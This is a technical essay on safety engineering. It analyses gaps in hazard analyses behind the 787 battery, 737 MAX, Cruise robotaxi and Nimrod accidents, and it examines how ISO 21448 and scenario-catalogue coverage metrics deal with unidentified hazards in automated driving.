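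FAA guidance told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve unusual forces on the controls. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for this aircraft as for its other models. A reviewer who compared the analysis with the guidance would have found that they agreed. The "major" hazard rating made later scrutiny less likely, because the design had to meet only the requirements for that rating.

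Boeing had one good opportunity to reconsider the hazard in March 2016, when it decided to revise MCAS to improve handling near a stall at low speed. It had first designed the software for higher speeds. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so the revision let MCAS move it further. Boeing reassessed the hazard by having pilots fly the revised version in a simulator, and left the rating at "major". But the reassessment relied on the same assumption about pilots as the original analysis, so it couldn't reveal that the assumption was wrong.

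### The robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise's hazard analysis is not public, so outsiders have to infer its contents from the car's design. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that after a collision the company's cars would either stay where they were or pull over out of traffic, depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The engineers had clearly considered collisions with pedestrians, but it is harder to tell whether they had considered a pedestrian who was still underneath the car.

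On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the path of a Nissan, which hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

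Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant sensors just before the impact. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Even after a side impact, the car should have stayed where it was because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The car stopped after 20 feet only because it detected a slipping wheel. Exponent found no faults in the sense of broken hardware or software.

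Almost five seconds before the car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and for the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked those paths only against the car's own route, and its planning didn't cover collisions between other road users.

Both investigations excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices, so it is hard to say why the gap survived. California's regulators had let the company operate without safety drivers and charge for rides, but the investigations do not establish how closely anyone had examined what the cars did after a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, suggested that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged a design that moved quickly out of the way. This is a reasonable guess. Pulling over was meant as a precaution, like freezing the controls in Kletz's reactor,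 and people may be slower to look for hazards in a precaution.

After the accident, some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided against grounding the fleet. These reactions do not show that anyone had considered and rejected the scenario beforehand, but they suggest that it might have been dismissed if a colleague had raised it.

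Three weeks later, Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one such collision every 10 to 100 weeks.

Koopman thinks the car should have waited for a human before moving. Remote operators connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. A rule to wait for them would have worked here even if nobody had foreseen a person under the car, but it would also leave more cars stopped in traffic. He also advises readers to assume that both investigations, one of them heavily redacted, present the company as favourably as possible.

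### The Nimrod's hot pipe

The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, notes in a summary of the case that the duct ran close to fuel pipes. BAE Systems, which prepared the aircraft's safety case, identified the danger of a fire there and numbered it H73.

BAE did not finish assessing hazard H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces part of the official inquiry's summary, which states that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was both. According to Army Technology, however, the head of the project team, Baber, told the inquest that an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action. Both accounts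 could be true if BAE left the entry unfinished and somebody graded it later.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who had led the inquiry, called it "an accident waiting to happen" in his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. He said the cause was leaking fuel that met an exposed part of the hot duct.

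The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed careless work at BAE and an attitude that made such work acceptable. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Those 30 years were real evidence, but only about the way the RAF had used the aircraft during that time, and both the operational profile and the condition of the aircraft had changed. SPE's summary mentions heavy use in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the difficulty of maintaining old aircraft whose retirement the government kept postponing.

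Unlike Boeing's assumption about battery cells, this gap was easy to see. A reviewer could have found it by counting the open entries, without knowing anything about fuel or hot air. According to DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, the inquiry led the ministry to set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. That remedy fits a case in which nobody had the independence to refuse an unfinished document.

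### Sorting the gaps

An approved analysis can miss a hazard entirely, list it with a false assumption, give it the wrong severity, or go out of date when the design changes. The four accidents fit these categories only roughly:

| Case | Never listed | False assumption | Wrong severity | Outdated by a design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 | No | Runaway stays in one cell | Yes, short circuit treated as venting without fire | Partly, since the final battery differed from the one in the nail test |
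| 737 MAX | No | Pilots recognise the fault and respond at once | Yes, rated "major" | No, Boeing reassessed it but kept the rating |
| Cruise | Possibly | The car knows where the person is after a collision | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nimrod | No | Thirty years of flying show that it is safe | Unclear; the grade "improbable" concerns likelihood | The aircraft's use and condition changed |

Every row contains a false assumption, and for the two Boeing aircraft these assumptions led to the wrong severity rating. Venting without fire would have been the right category if thermal runaway stayed in one cell, and "major" might have been fair if pilots responded at once. Someone who reviewed only the ratings would have seen the result of the error but not the assumption that caused it.

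The Nimrod accident belongs in a separate category, for hazards that analysts list but do not finish assessing. A better search for hazards would not have helped. Using HAZOP or STPA to add fifty more to the log might even have made things worse, by adding to the entries that an overstretched team left open.

Which accidents belong in the column for hazards that nobody listed depends on how precisely one describes the hazard. Boeing listed "short circuit inside a cell" but not "short circuit that spreads to eight cells and starts a fire". It listed "MCAS acts when it shouldn't" but not "MCAS acts when it shouldn't while the stick shaker is going and the airspeeds disagree". Almost any accident belongs in the column if the hazard is described in enough detail, and almost none does if the description is as broad as "aircraft catches fire", which everybody lists.

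A company's claim that it examined every item on its hazard list can be true even when the accident wasn't on the list. Whether the list was complete matters less if each entry records how the analysts assumed the event would unfold. A reviewer can challenge the assumption or the evidence in an entry such as "short circuit inside a cell; assumes no spread; evidence: one nail test, cool ungrounded battery".

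### What four accidents can prove

These accidents show that an approved hazard analysis can still be incomplete. Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee completeness either, since the analysis of the 787's battery omitted a hazard even though three companies and a regulator were involved.

Accident reports can't show how often analysts miss hazards. The miss rate is the number of hazards that analysts missed divided by the number that existed, and accident reports supply neither figure. Nobody holds an inquiry when an engineer notices that a hot duct runs past a fuel pipe and moves the duct, and missed hazards go unreported until the conditions for an accident arise. Suppose analysts in one industry face 10,000 hazards and miss 1% of them, while those in another face 200 and miss half. Each industry then has 100 missed hazards in service. If four of those have caused accidents so far, each industry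 has four accident reports, although analysts in the second are fifty times more likely to miss a hazard.

The same problem affects the lessons people draw. The 787 analysis had an unstated assumption and a single test, but many approved analyses of systems that work well may have both. If so, these features are weak signs of a dangerous analysis. Boeing's assumptions about pilots provide a small comparison, because the company used them on every model. Either the assumptions are usually right, or the other models haven't yet had the kind of fault that would prove them wrong, and we can't tell which from two MAX accidents.

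This objection doesn't apply to some lessons, because they don't depend on frequencies. For example, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers state and justify their key assumptions. Reviewers would need to know those assumptions to challenge them even if the 787 were the only aircraft ever to have this problem.

Boeing's predicted rate of battery venting on the 787 was almost certainly wrong, even if investigators look only at the predictions that fail, out of the many an aircraft maker produces. If the rate had been right and ventings were independent, the chance of two or more in 52,000 hours would have been below 1 in 10,000, even counting the aircraft's two batteries separately. One would have to check more than ten thousand such predictions before expecting one to fail this badly by chance. This doesn't show whether Boeing's other estimates were right.

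To learn about those, somebody would have to examine analyses that had not led to an accident. After the battery fires, a joint FAA and Boeing team did something similar by reviewing the design, manufacture and assembly of the whole 787. In 2014 it concluded that the aircraft "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways of finding and correcting problems. This doesn't contradict the NTSB, since an aircraft can have one badly analysed battery and be sound in most other respects. But the team was judging its own employers, and its general approval of their processes doesn't show how many hazards those processes caught or missed.

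Records of near misses are more useful because they include cases where nobody got hurt. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US road safety regulator closed its investigation of Cruise, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five collisions and three injuries. These figures describe events on the road, not entries in a hazard log, so they give no miss rate either, but they give engineers many more chances to notice something the analysis left out.

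Lion Air had one such chance on the flight before the accident, when a different crew in the same aircraft had the same false sensor reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light.

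## How ISO 21448 treats scenarios nobody has identified

Exponent found nothing broken in the robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a dead sensor or a bug in the braking software. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that the older standard is based on the assumption that the intended design is safe, and that it addresses only departures from that design. But a car can do what its designers intended and still hit someone, perhaps because the designers never considered a particular road sign.

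ISO 21448 is meant for this kind of harm. Work on it started in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). ISO published a provisional edition in 2019 and the full edition in June 2022. The provisional edition was mainly for driver assistance, where a person still supervises the car. The full edition extends to cars that drive themselves and adds a clause on what to do once they are on the road. Neither edition covers hacking or owners who deliberately defeat a safeguard. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of using a fake hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

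### Insufficiencies and triggers

A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology that contributes to hazardous behaviour when set off by what ISO calls a triggering condition. In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's weak ability to tell signs from vehicles, which is present on every trip. The triggering condition is whatever makes it misread this particular sign, such as the sign's position on a bend. For anyone to get hurt, another car must also be close behind.

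This follows the same pattern as the kettle that boils dry with its lid open. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but covers them in a separate standard because they need different measures.

### The four areas

ISO sorts the scenarios a car may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car stops for a stationary lorry, as in its tests | Area 2: the radar takes a manhole cover for an obstacle |
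| Unknown | Area 4: the car copes with an odd trailer that nobody thought to test | Area 3: the car brakes for a reflection that nobody has thought of |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. When developers discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. They can then move it to Area 1 by improving the system or restricting its use, for instance by disabling automatic parking while the boot is open.

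In the 2019 edition, ISO called the right-hand column "unsafe", but by the 2021 draft it had changed the word to "hazardous", which fits the rest of the vocabulary better. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour, which may not hurt anybody. For example, a car might brake hard for no reason on an empty road. ISO's "unknown hazardous scenarios" therefore include some that would not lead to harm.

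### From hazard identification to the road

The 2019 edition includes a simplified example for automatic emergency braking (AEB). Developers first describe the system (Clause 5) and then look for hazardous behaviour (Clause 6). In this example, that behaviour is emergency braking when nothing is in the way, which could cause a rear-end collision. Developers can drop a behaviour from the analysis if it can do no harm or if people can generally control the result. Neither is true here, since the driver in front has no control over the car behind. The developers therefore set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable.

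Unlike ISO 26262, this screening doesn't take into account how often the dangerous situation arises. Putze and colleagues consider this a step backwards and complain that ISO gives no reason for it. One possible reason is that developers at this stage haven't yet looked for the triggers, so they would be guessing at the frequency. The stricter screening made a difference when Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analysed the hazard of a hands-off driving feature switching on where it shouldn't. They gave this hazard the lowest rating under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible, but ISO 21448 required an assessment of its residual risk.

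In Clause 7, the developers search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They start from each component's known limits and look for scenarios that would expose those limits. They also start from road conditions and work back to the components. ISO mentions HAZOP, FMEA and STPA as suitable methods. For the AEB radar, the developers find that manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can all return an echo like an obstacle's. They respond by limiting how hard or how long the car brakes (Clause 8), and then plan their tests (Clause 9).

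Clause 10 covers the known scenarios. In the example, the developers try each one on a test track, in simulation or on long drives, and eliminate all but one, a drinks can moving in front of the car, which they accept because they assume it is very rare. The example gives no figure for "very rare", and a reviewer of a real safety case should ask for one. But the developers at least write their assumption down, whereas Boeing did not write down its assumption about the spread of heat between battery cells.

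Under ISO 21448, a known scenario can be unacceptable even if its average risk is low. For example, the standard rules out cases where the automatic emergency braking (AEB) system brakes too hard every time a car passes a particular structure. This might add almost nothing to the risk across the whole fleet, but someone who drives past the structure twice a day would face most of the added risk.

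Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Developers have no list of these to work through, so they have to show that the total residual risk from them meets the acceptance criterion. The 2019 edition suggests a dozen methods, including long road tests, randomised inputs and comparison with existing systems. It also recommends varied test drives, including in Seoul at rush hour and in Las Vegas at night, where there are far more lights than on a normal road. Test drivers might behave unnaturally if they knew the purpose of the test, so ISO suggests telling them they are checking the sound system.

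Developers add any newly found hazardous scenario to Area 2 and return to the earlier steps. When they have finished, a review recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection (Clause 12). The 2022 edition adds monitoring in the field (Clause 13). Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that this includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

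### Deriving a validation target

A test team needs a validation target as well as an acceptance criterion, because the criterion doesn't specify how much driving is enough. The target could be a distance to cover without any hazardous behaviour. The annexes of ISO 21448 derive a target for false activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB). The example below uses a simplified version of that method with invented numbers.

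The acceptance criterion is based on how often drivers already run into the car in front. If a country's cars travel 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, that is one collision per 5 million km. False activations must not cause collisions more often than this.

Most false activations don't cause a collision. Suppose a car is following closely in one case out of 10, and its driver fails to stop in time in half of those. One false activation in 20 then leads to a collision, so the tolerable rate of false activations is one per 250,000 km. In the 2019 edition, ISO estimates the share of false activations that lead to a collision by simulating pairs of cars at the same speed, with gaps and reaction times drawn from known distributions.

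Finally, the team needs enough driving to rule out luck. If false activations occur independently at a constant rate λ per km, the chance of seeing none in τ km is e^(−λτ). To keep that chance at or below 5% for a system at the limit of what is tolerable, the team needs

τ = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

or about 750,000 km without a false activation. Without the previous step, the figure would be 15 million km. If the car brakes for nothing even once, it fails. The team can't simply drive a bit further to make up for it, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, because extra attempts would give a bad system more chances to pass.

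This method is attractive because nobody has to know what the triggers are. A false activation counts whether the trigger was a road sign, a drinks can or something no engineer had imagined. Clause 11 therefore calls for a probability claim, which developers can support without claiming that their list of triggers is complete.

The test can also miss a real trigger whose risk is acceptable. For example, a trigger that makes the car brake once every 10 million km has only about a 7% chance of occurring during the 750,000 km test. A fleet of a million cars, each driving 12,000 km a year, would meet it 1,200 times a year and have about 60 collisions. If the test missed it, the scenario would remain unidentified, but the risk would be well within the criterion, which allows that fleet 2,400 collisions a year.

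Like any probability claim, this one needs an operational profile. In ISO's sample plan, 50% of the test driving is by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk. If customers drive mostly at night, the 750,000 km may be weak evidence about their driving. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation is valid only if the test driving sufficiently covers the relevant scenarios, including the unknown ones, and that the team has to argue for this separately, for example through its choice of routes. The team therefore has to decide how much variety is enough without help from the formula.

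As Betschinske and colleagues interpret it, the benchmark also allows AEB to cause as many collisions as it could prevent. They add that real systems don't prevent all of these, so total collisions could rise. If AEB prevented half of the 100,000 collisions and caused another 100,000, the country would have 150,000. They suggest an extra factor to correct for this.

Putze and colleagues found three further problems in the 2022 version of the calculation. Some of its probabilities omit conditions they depend on. The calculation is done for one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several may lead to the same injury and the criterion should apply to their sum. It also uses figures such as the chance of a car close behind as if they described only traffic, when they may depend on the system itself. In their example of ice falling from a lorry, a self-driving car that prefers motorways, or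 works only in traffic jams, will spend more time behind lorries than one that doesn't, so its makers can't use the exposure figure from ordinary driving.

The first two problems look fixable, and Putze and colleagues propose a formula that adds up the separate routes to harm. But the sum includes only the triggers and behaviours that the developers have identified, so it can't bound the risk from unidentified ones. The third problem gets worse with automation, because the more decisions the car makes, the fewer of these figures are independent of the car.

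Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, report that deriving the target in the same way for highly automated cars makes the required driving distance impractically long. They assessed ten ways of reducing it, including simulation and deliberately difficult routes. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

Developers can also follow ISO 21448 without calculating risk. The annexes are only guidance, and Putze and colleagues found that none of the binding requirements on hazards, triggers or test strategy requires developers to quantify it. One company could follow the standard using evidence from a million kilometres of driving, and another using a panel of experts who judged the risk acceptable.

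### What the four areas leave undefined

The 2022 edition defines 34 terms but not "known". If a radar supplier has seen drinks cans trigger its sensor and the car maker hasn't, the scenario is in Area 2 for the supplier and Area 3 for the maker. ISO encourages the companies in a project to share what they know, but the diagram doesn't show this difference. It therefore merges two of the kinds of surprise that Aven separated. The maker could learn about the cans by phoning the supplier, but finding a trigger unknown to everyone might take a million kilometres of driving.

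ISO 21448 doesn't define "hazardous behaviour" either. Putze and colleagues show that the obvious ways to work out its meaning are circular, because the standard defines a hazard by reference to hazardous behaviour. They suggest defining it as "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and a hazard as a potential source of harm. This is an easy fix, and engineers can probably manage without it in most cases.

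The size of an area is harder to define. The 2019 edition invites readers to imagine it as the proportion of scenarios in the area, but its goal for Area 3 equates the area with "the risk of the unknown". According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the 2022 edition measures size by the number of scenarios and warns that this isn't the same as their risk.

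The number of scenarios depends on how finely their parameters are divided. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, describe a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. That could be one scenario, 41 × 5 = 205 if the speeds go up in whole numbers, or more with finer steps. A developer could roughly double the size of Area 1 by halving the steps for one of the speeds. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that ISO 21448 provides 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set. Percentages of a written catalogue avoid this difficulty because the catalogue fixes the units in advance, but they cover only the scenarios in it.

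Birkemeyer and colleagues note that whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the car. The drinks can may be harmless to a version that brakes gently and hazardous to the next version, which brakes harder. A chart in the 2019 edition of the ISO document shows a similar effect, with the average distance between unintended behaviours rising as developers fix problems and dropping when they add a feature. The document recommends retesting the known triggers before every release. Nobody can retest unknown triggers individually, so the team must either repeat the long drives after each update or argue that the earlier drives are still valid evidence.

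Defenders of the diagram can reply that it was never meant to measure anything. ISO describes the areas as a "mental model" for organising the document, and the decision to release a car depends on acceptance criteria and validation targets. Even without measuring the areas, a team that asks what might be in Area 3 will probably look harder than one that considers only its list of faults.

This is a good defence of the diagram as a guide to work, but ISO doesn't use it only that way. In the 2019 edition, ISO also tells developers to argue that Areas 2 and 3 are "sufficiently small". In a safety case, that phrase adds nothing to the statement that the car met its validation target, and readers may take it to mean that somebody has measured what remains unknown. A reviewer who sees it should ask for the target, the distance driven and the software version.

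### Waymo and the construction zones

Field monitoring matters because some scenarios appear only in use. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US for the second time that year.

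Whether the first few of these incidents belong in Area 3 depends on how precisely one describes the hazard, as with the short circuit in the 787's battery. Construction zones in general were known, since ISO's 2019 edition lists "a construction site" among the driving scenarios that developers should consider. But Waymo may have missed some more specific combination of cones, signs and lane closures. After the first few incursions the scenario was known on any description, so the later ones involved a known hazardous scenario that the company hadn't yet fixed.

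Stopping freeway rides is a restriction of use, one of the remedies in Clause 8. It works even if the engineers don't fully understand the cause, because cars that stay off freeways can't enter freeway construction zones. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

Waymo says its cars crash less often than human drivers do. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the regulator's decision unreasonable, because cars with a low average crash rate can still fail repeatedly in one type of situation. For this reason, ISO 21448 doesn't let a low average excuse a known scenario.

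### UL 4600 and the UN rules

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, addresses unidentified scenarios through the safety case. Developers must argue that their product is safe, respond to long lists of things they might have forgotten, and track measurements in service that would reveal false assumptions. Putze and colleagues, who cite the 2022 edition, consider ISO 21448 sparse in requirements by comparison. UL 4600's lists help with hazards that others have already encountered. For other hazards, the standard relies on detecting problems early, much as Clause 13 of ISO 21448 does.

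The 2022 version of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the people who assess a manufacturer to be competent in ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles went further and accepted compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Developers can comply without giving any numbers, so the assessor has to judge how much evidence about unknown scenarios is enough.

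## Measuring coverage against a catalogue of scenarios

An assessor can't learn much from the distance a car has driven in testing. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that each mile provides less evidence if the car keeps driving the same quiet motorway. Many researchers prefer to write a catalogue of scenario types and calculate the share they have tested or observed, which is called the catalogue coverage. This is a list claim expressed as a percentage, but readers can easily mistake 100% coverage for a claim about everything the car will meet.

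### From a description to a test

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges. For the cut-in, these might be the automated car's speed (80 to 130 km/h), the gap when the other car moves over (10 to 60 m) and how much slower the other car is going (0 to 40 km/h). A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as 105 km/h, 27.5 m and 15 km/h. Engineers need a concrete scenario before they can run a test.

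Speeds and distances vary continuously, so even this one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Testers make the number finite by choosing a tolerance and letting each test represent all the values within it. If each test covers a range of 10 km/h for each speed and 5 m for the gap, the cut-in needs 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 tests. Halving all three ranges raises that to 1,600. A scenario with ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, needs 10 billion tests, which would take more than 300 years at one simulated test a second.

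de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, therefore count broader categories. They adopt two requirements from earlier work on testing robots: a coverage metric should give a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of failures found doesn't qualify, because nobody knows the total.

### How the percentages work

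With tag-based coverage, analysts check whether a collection of recorded scenarios includes the relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD). They choose a set of categories, such as "cut-in", and a set of tags, such as "truck". N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L, and n is the number of examples the analysts want of each combination. Then

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n · |L| · |C|)

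where the sum runs over every tag and category, |L| is the number of tags and |C| the number of categories. Because of the minimum, extra examples of a common combination can't make up for missing examples of a rare one. These are nine of the counts that de Gelder and colleagues obtained from motorway recordings:

| Tag | Following a cruising vehicle | Changing lane with a vehicle behind | Merging into an occupied lane |
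|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 102,111 | 2,147 | 819 |
| Vehicle changing lane to the left | 6,771 | 32 | 13 |
| Vehicle changing lane to the right | 4,154 | 12 | 15 |

With n = 10, every cell has enough examples, so the table's coverage is 100%. With n = 20, three cells have too few, and coverage is (6 × 20 + 12 + 13 + 15) / (20 × 9), or 89%.

Time-based coverage is a check on the categories themselves. If M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at instant t, and |T| is the number of instants in the recording, then

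time coverage = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n · |T|)

With n = 1, this is the share of the recording during which at least one scenario is occurring. Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant vehicles that take part in at least one scenario, where the relevant vehicles could be, for example, all those that come within 50 m.

Zhao and colleagues work with the parameters instead. They multiply the widths of the ranges to get a total volume, which for the cut-in is 50 km/h × 50 m × 40 km/h. A parameter with separate values, such as day or night, multiplies the total by the number of values. Each test gets a small box around it, and

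volume coverage = verified volume / total volume

where the verified volume consists of the boxes whose tests the car passed. Zhao and colleagues say they are "optimistically" assuming that people can agree on the size of the box.

Combinatorial coverage helps when many conditions vary at once. Suppose a test has ten conditions (weather, light, road surface and so on) with three possible values each. That makes 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values, such as rain with darkness. Pairwise coverage is the share of those pairs that occur in at least one test, and about 15 well-chosen tests can include them all. But 15 tests can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 possible triples. If the car fails only when rain, darkness and worn lane markings coincide, testers may well miss the failure even with 100% pairwise coverage.

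### The missing quarter of the motorway

De Gelder and colleagues tried their metrics on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles as the "ego vehicle", meaning they described events from its position. They used software to search for ten categories of scenario, including the three in the table, and found more than 200,000 scenarios.

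With 18 tags and n = 10, tag coverage was 100%. For n = 100, the published counts give about 97%. But time coverage of the same data was only about 75%. During the remaining quarter of the time, either there were no other vehicles around or none of them fitted any of the ten descriptions.

De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the time coverage to 100%. This would require no new recordings or vehicle tests. They also note that two very general categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough for 100%. Time coverage therefore depends on how well a set of descriptions fits a recording, and anyone can raise it by making the descriptions vaguer.

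The new category would also lower the tag coverage. A scenario with no leading vehicle can't have the tag "same lane in front", so one of the 198 combinations would always be empty and the score could not exceed 99.5%. The analysts could remove that combination as impossible, but some combinations are harder to judge. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a cut-in on a single-lane road, which they call far less likely. Analysts should therefore not expect many examples, but a driver who cuts in there may be more dangerous than one who changes lanes on a motorway.

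The actor-based results were more useful. When the researchers counted only vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 m, every one belonged to some scenario. Coverage dropped substantially when they included other lanes or vehicles behind, because none of the ten categories gives a main role to a vehicle two lanes away. An engineer worried about fast traffic approaching from behind could see from this that the catalogue needed more categories.

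This was a demonstration, and de Gelder and colleagues say that a real catalogue would have many more categories and tags. They also distinguish coverage from completeness and warn that data can score well on coverage while missing important information. In HighD, for example, the only tags for vehicle types are "car" and "truck", so the lack of motorcycles doesn't reduce the score.

### From a full catalogue to a safe car

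A developer who argues from "we covered 100% of the catalogue" to "the system is covered" must first show that the car passed the tests. The 2,992 cut-ins in HighD show how people drive, and an automated car might handle none of them. A car can also pass a test by luck. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two cars that approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than 10 m further back than the other, they miss each other even if the automated car ignores the other car.

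Even when the passes are meaningful, the argument works only if the catalogue is complete, its parameters are the ones that affect the car's behaviour, and one instance of each scenario type represents the rest.

### What catalogues leave out

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios, all from before 2023. They compared the methods with a five-level description of the road environment: the road itself, its equipment such as signs and markings, temporary changes, moving objects, and weather. No automated method covered the real world completely. Every method that dealt with all five levels still left something out, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a traffic light with a defective bulb, motorbikes or snow.

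On average, the methods covered temporary changes, such as construction sites, the least. Waymo's cars later had trouble with construction sites. This may be a coincidence, since the review covers published methods and not Waymo's own catalogue, but one would expect such a gap if researchers concentrate on traffic.

A developer can quickly add gravel to a catalogue, but the reviewers already knew about gravel. Their method could not reveal anything that neither they nor the people who wrote the catalogue had thought of. Using recorded data instead of experts only partly solves this. As Neurohr and colleagues explain, it assumes that whatever matters leaves a trace in the recordings, and somebody still has to choose where to drive and what to record. A complete catalogue can also go out of date before the car is on sale, because of new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, or human drivers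 who behave differently around automated cars.

Birkemeyer and colleagues think a limited ODD can be covered. This seems right for a shuttle on a single fenced route in dry weather, although the shuttle may still meet conditions outside its ODD, such as snow. De Gelder and colleagues call the conditions a vehicle actually meets the "target operational domain", and leave open how to measure how much of that domain the ODD includes.

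### Parameters nobody would list

Even a catalogue with the right types of scenario can omit parameters that matter. The people who compile it choose the parameters for each scenario, and anything they leave out stays at whatever value the test happens to have. In earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, some autopilots passed a test and then failed when the researchers rotated the whole layout on the map, keeping every relative distance and speed the same. Few people would think to list a junction's compass direction as a parameter, because it makes no difference to a human driver.

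Adding a vehicle that should be irrelevant can have a similar effect. In simulation, the LMDrive autopilot merged ahead of a car that was 35 m from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but the second car should not have changed the decision.

These results make it hard to say when two tests are the same. Li and colleagues mention a test generator that produced 52 crashes. They count only four as distinct, because the others differed only in objects irrelevant to the driving. Without removing such duplicates, a developer could reach n = 10 with ten copies of one situation. But LMDrive's behaviour shows that a tester can't always tell from the traffic alone which objects are irrelevant to a particular autopilot.

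### How a grid steps over a failure

In the cut-in example, 200 tests at the centres of their boxes give a volume coverage of 100%. The tests use ten gaps, from 12.5 m to 57.5 m in steps of 5 m. Suppose the car uses one radar for close objects and another for distant ones, and its software briefly loses any vehicle that cuts in between 29 and 31 m ahead, where one radar takes over from the other. The car passes all the tests at 27.5 m and 32.5 m. The boxes for those tests cover every gap from 25 to 35 m, so the whole region where the car fails counts as verified.

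This region is 4% of the range of gaps. If the testers had drawn 200 gaps at random instead, the chance of missing it would have been about 0.03%. The grid does badly because it tests only ten different gaps, 20 times each. But random tests don't help much if the failure also depends on the speeds. If it occurs only within a 2 km/h band of each speed, it takes up 0.008% of the volume, and 200 random tests have less than a 2% chance of finding it.

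Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for automated driving in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (Adolph, Schütt and colleagues, 2024) cites their conclusion that a grid with fixed steps may overlook critical scenarios even when the steps are fairly small.

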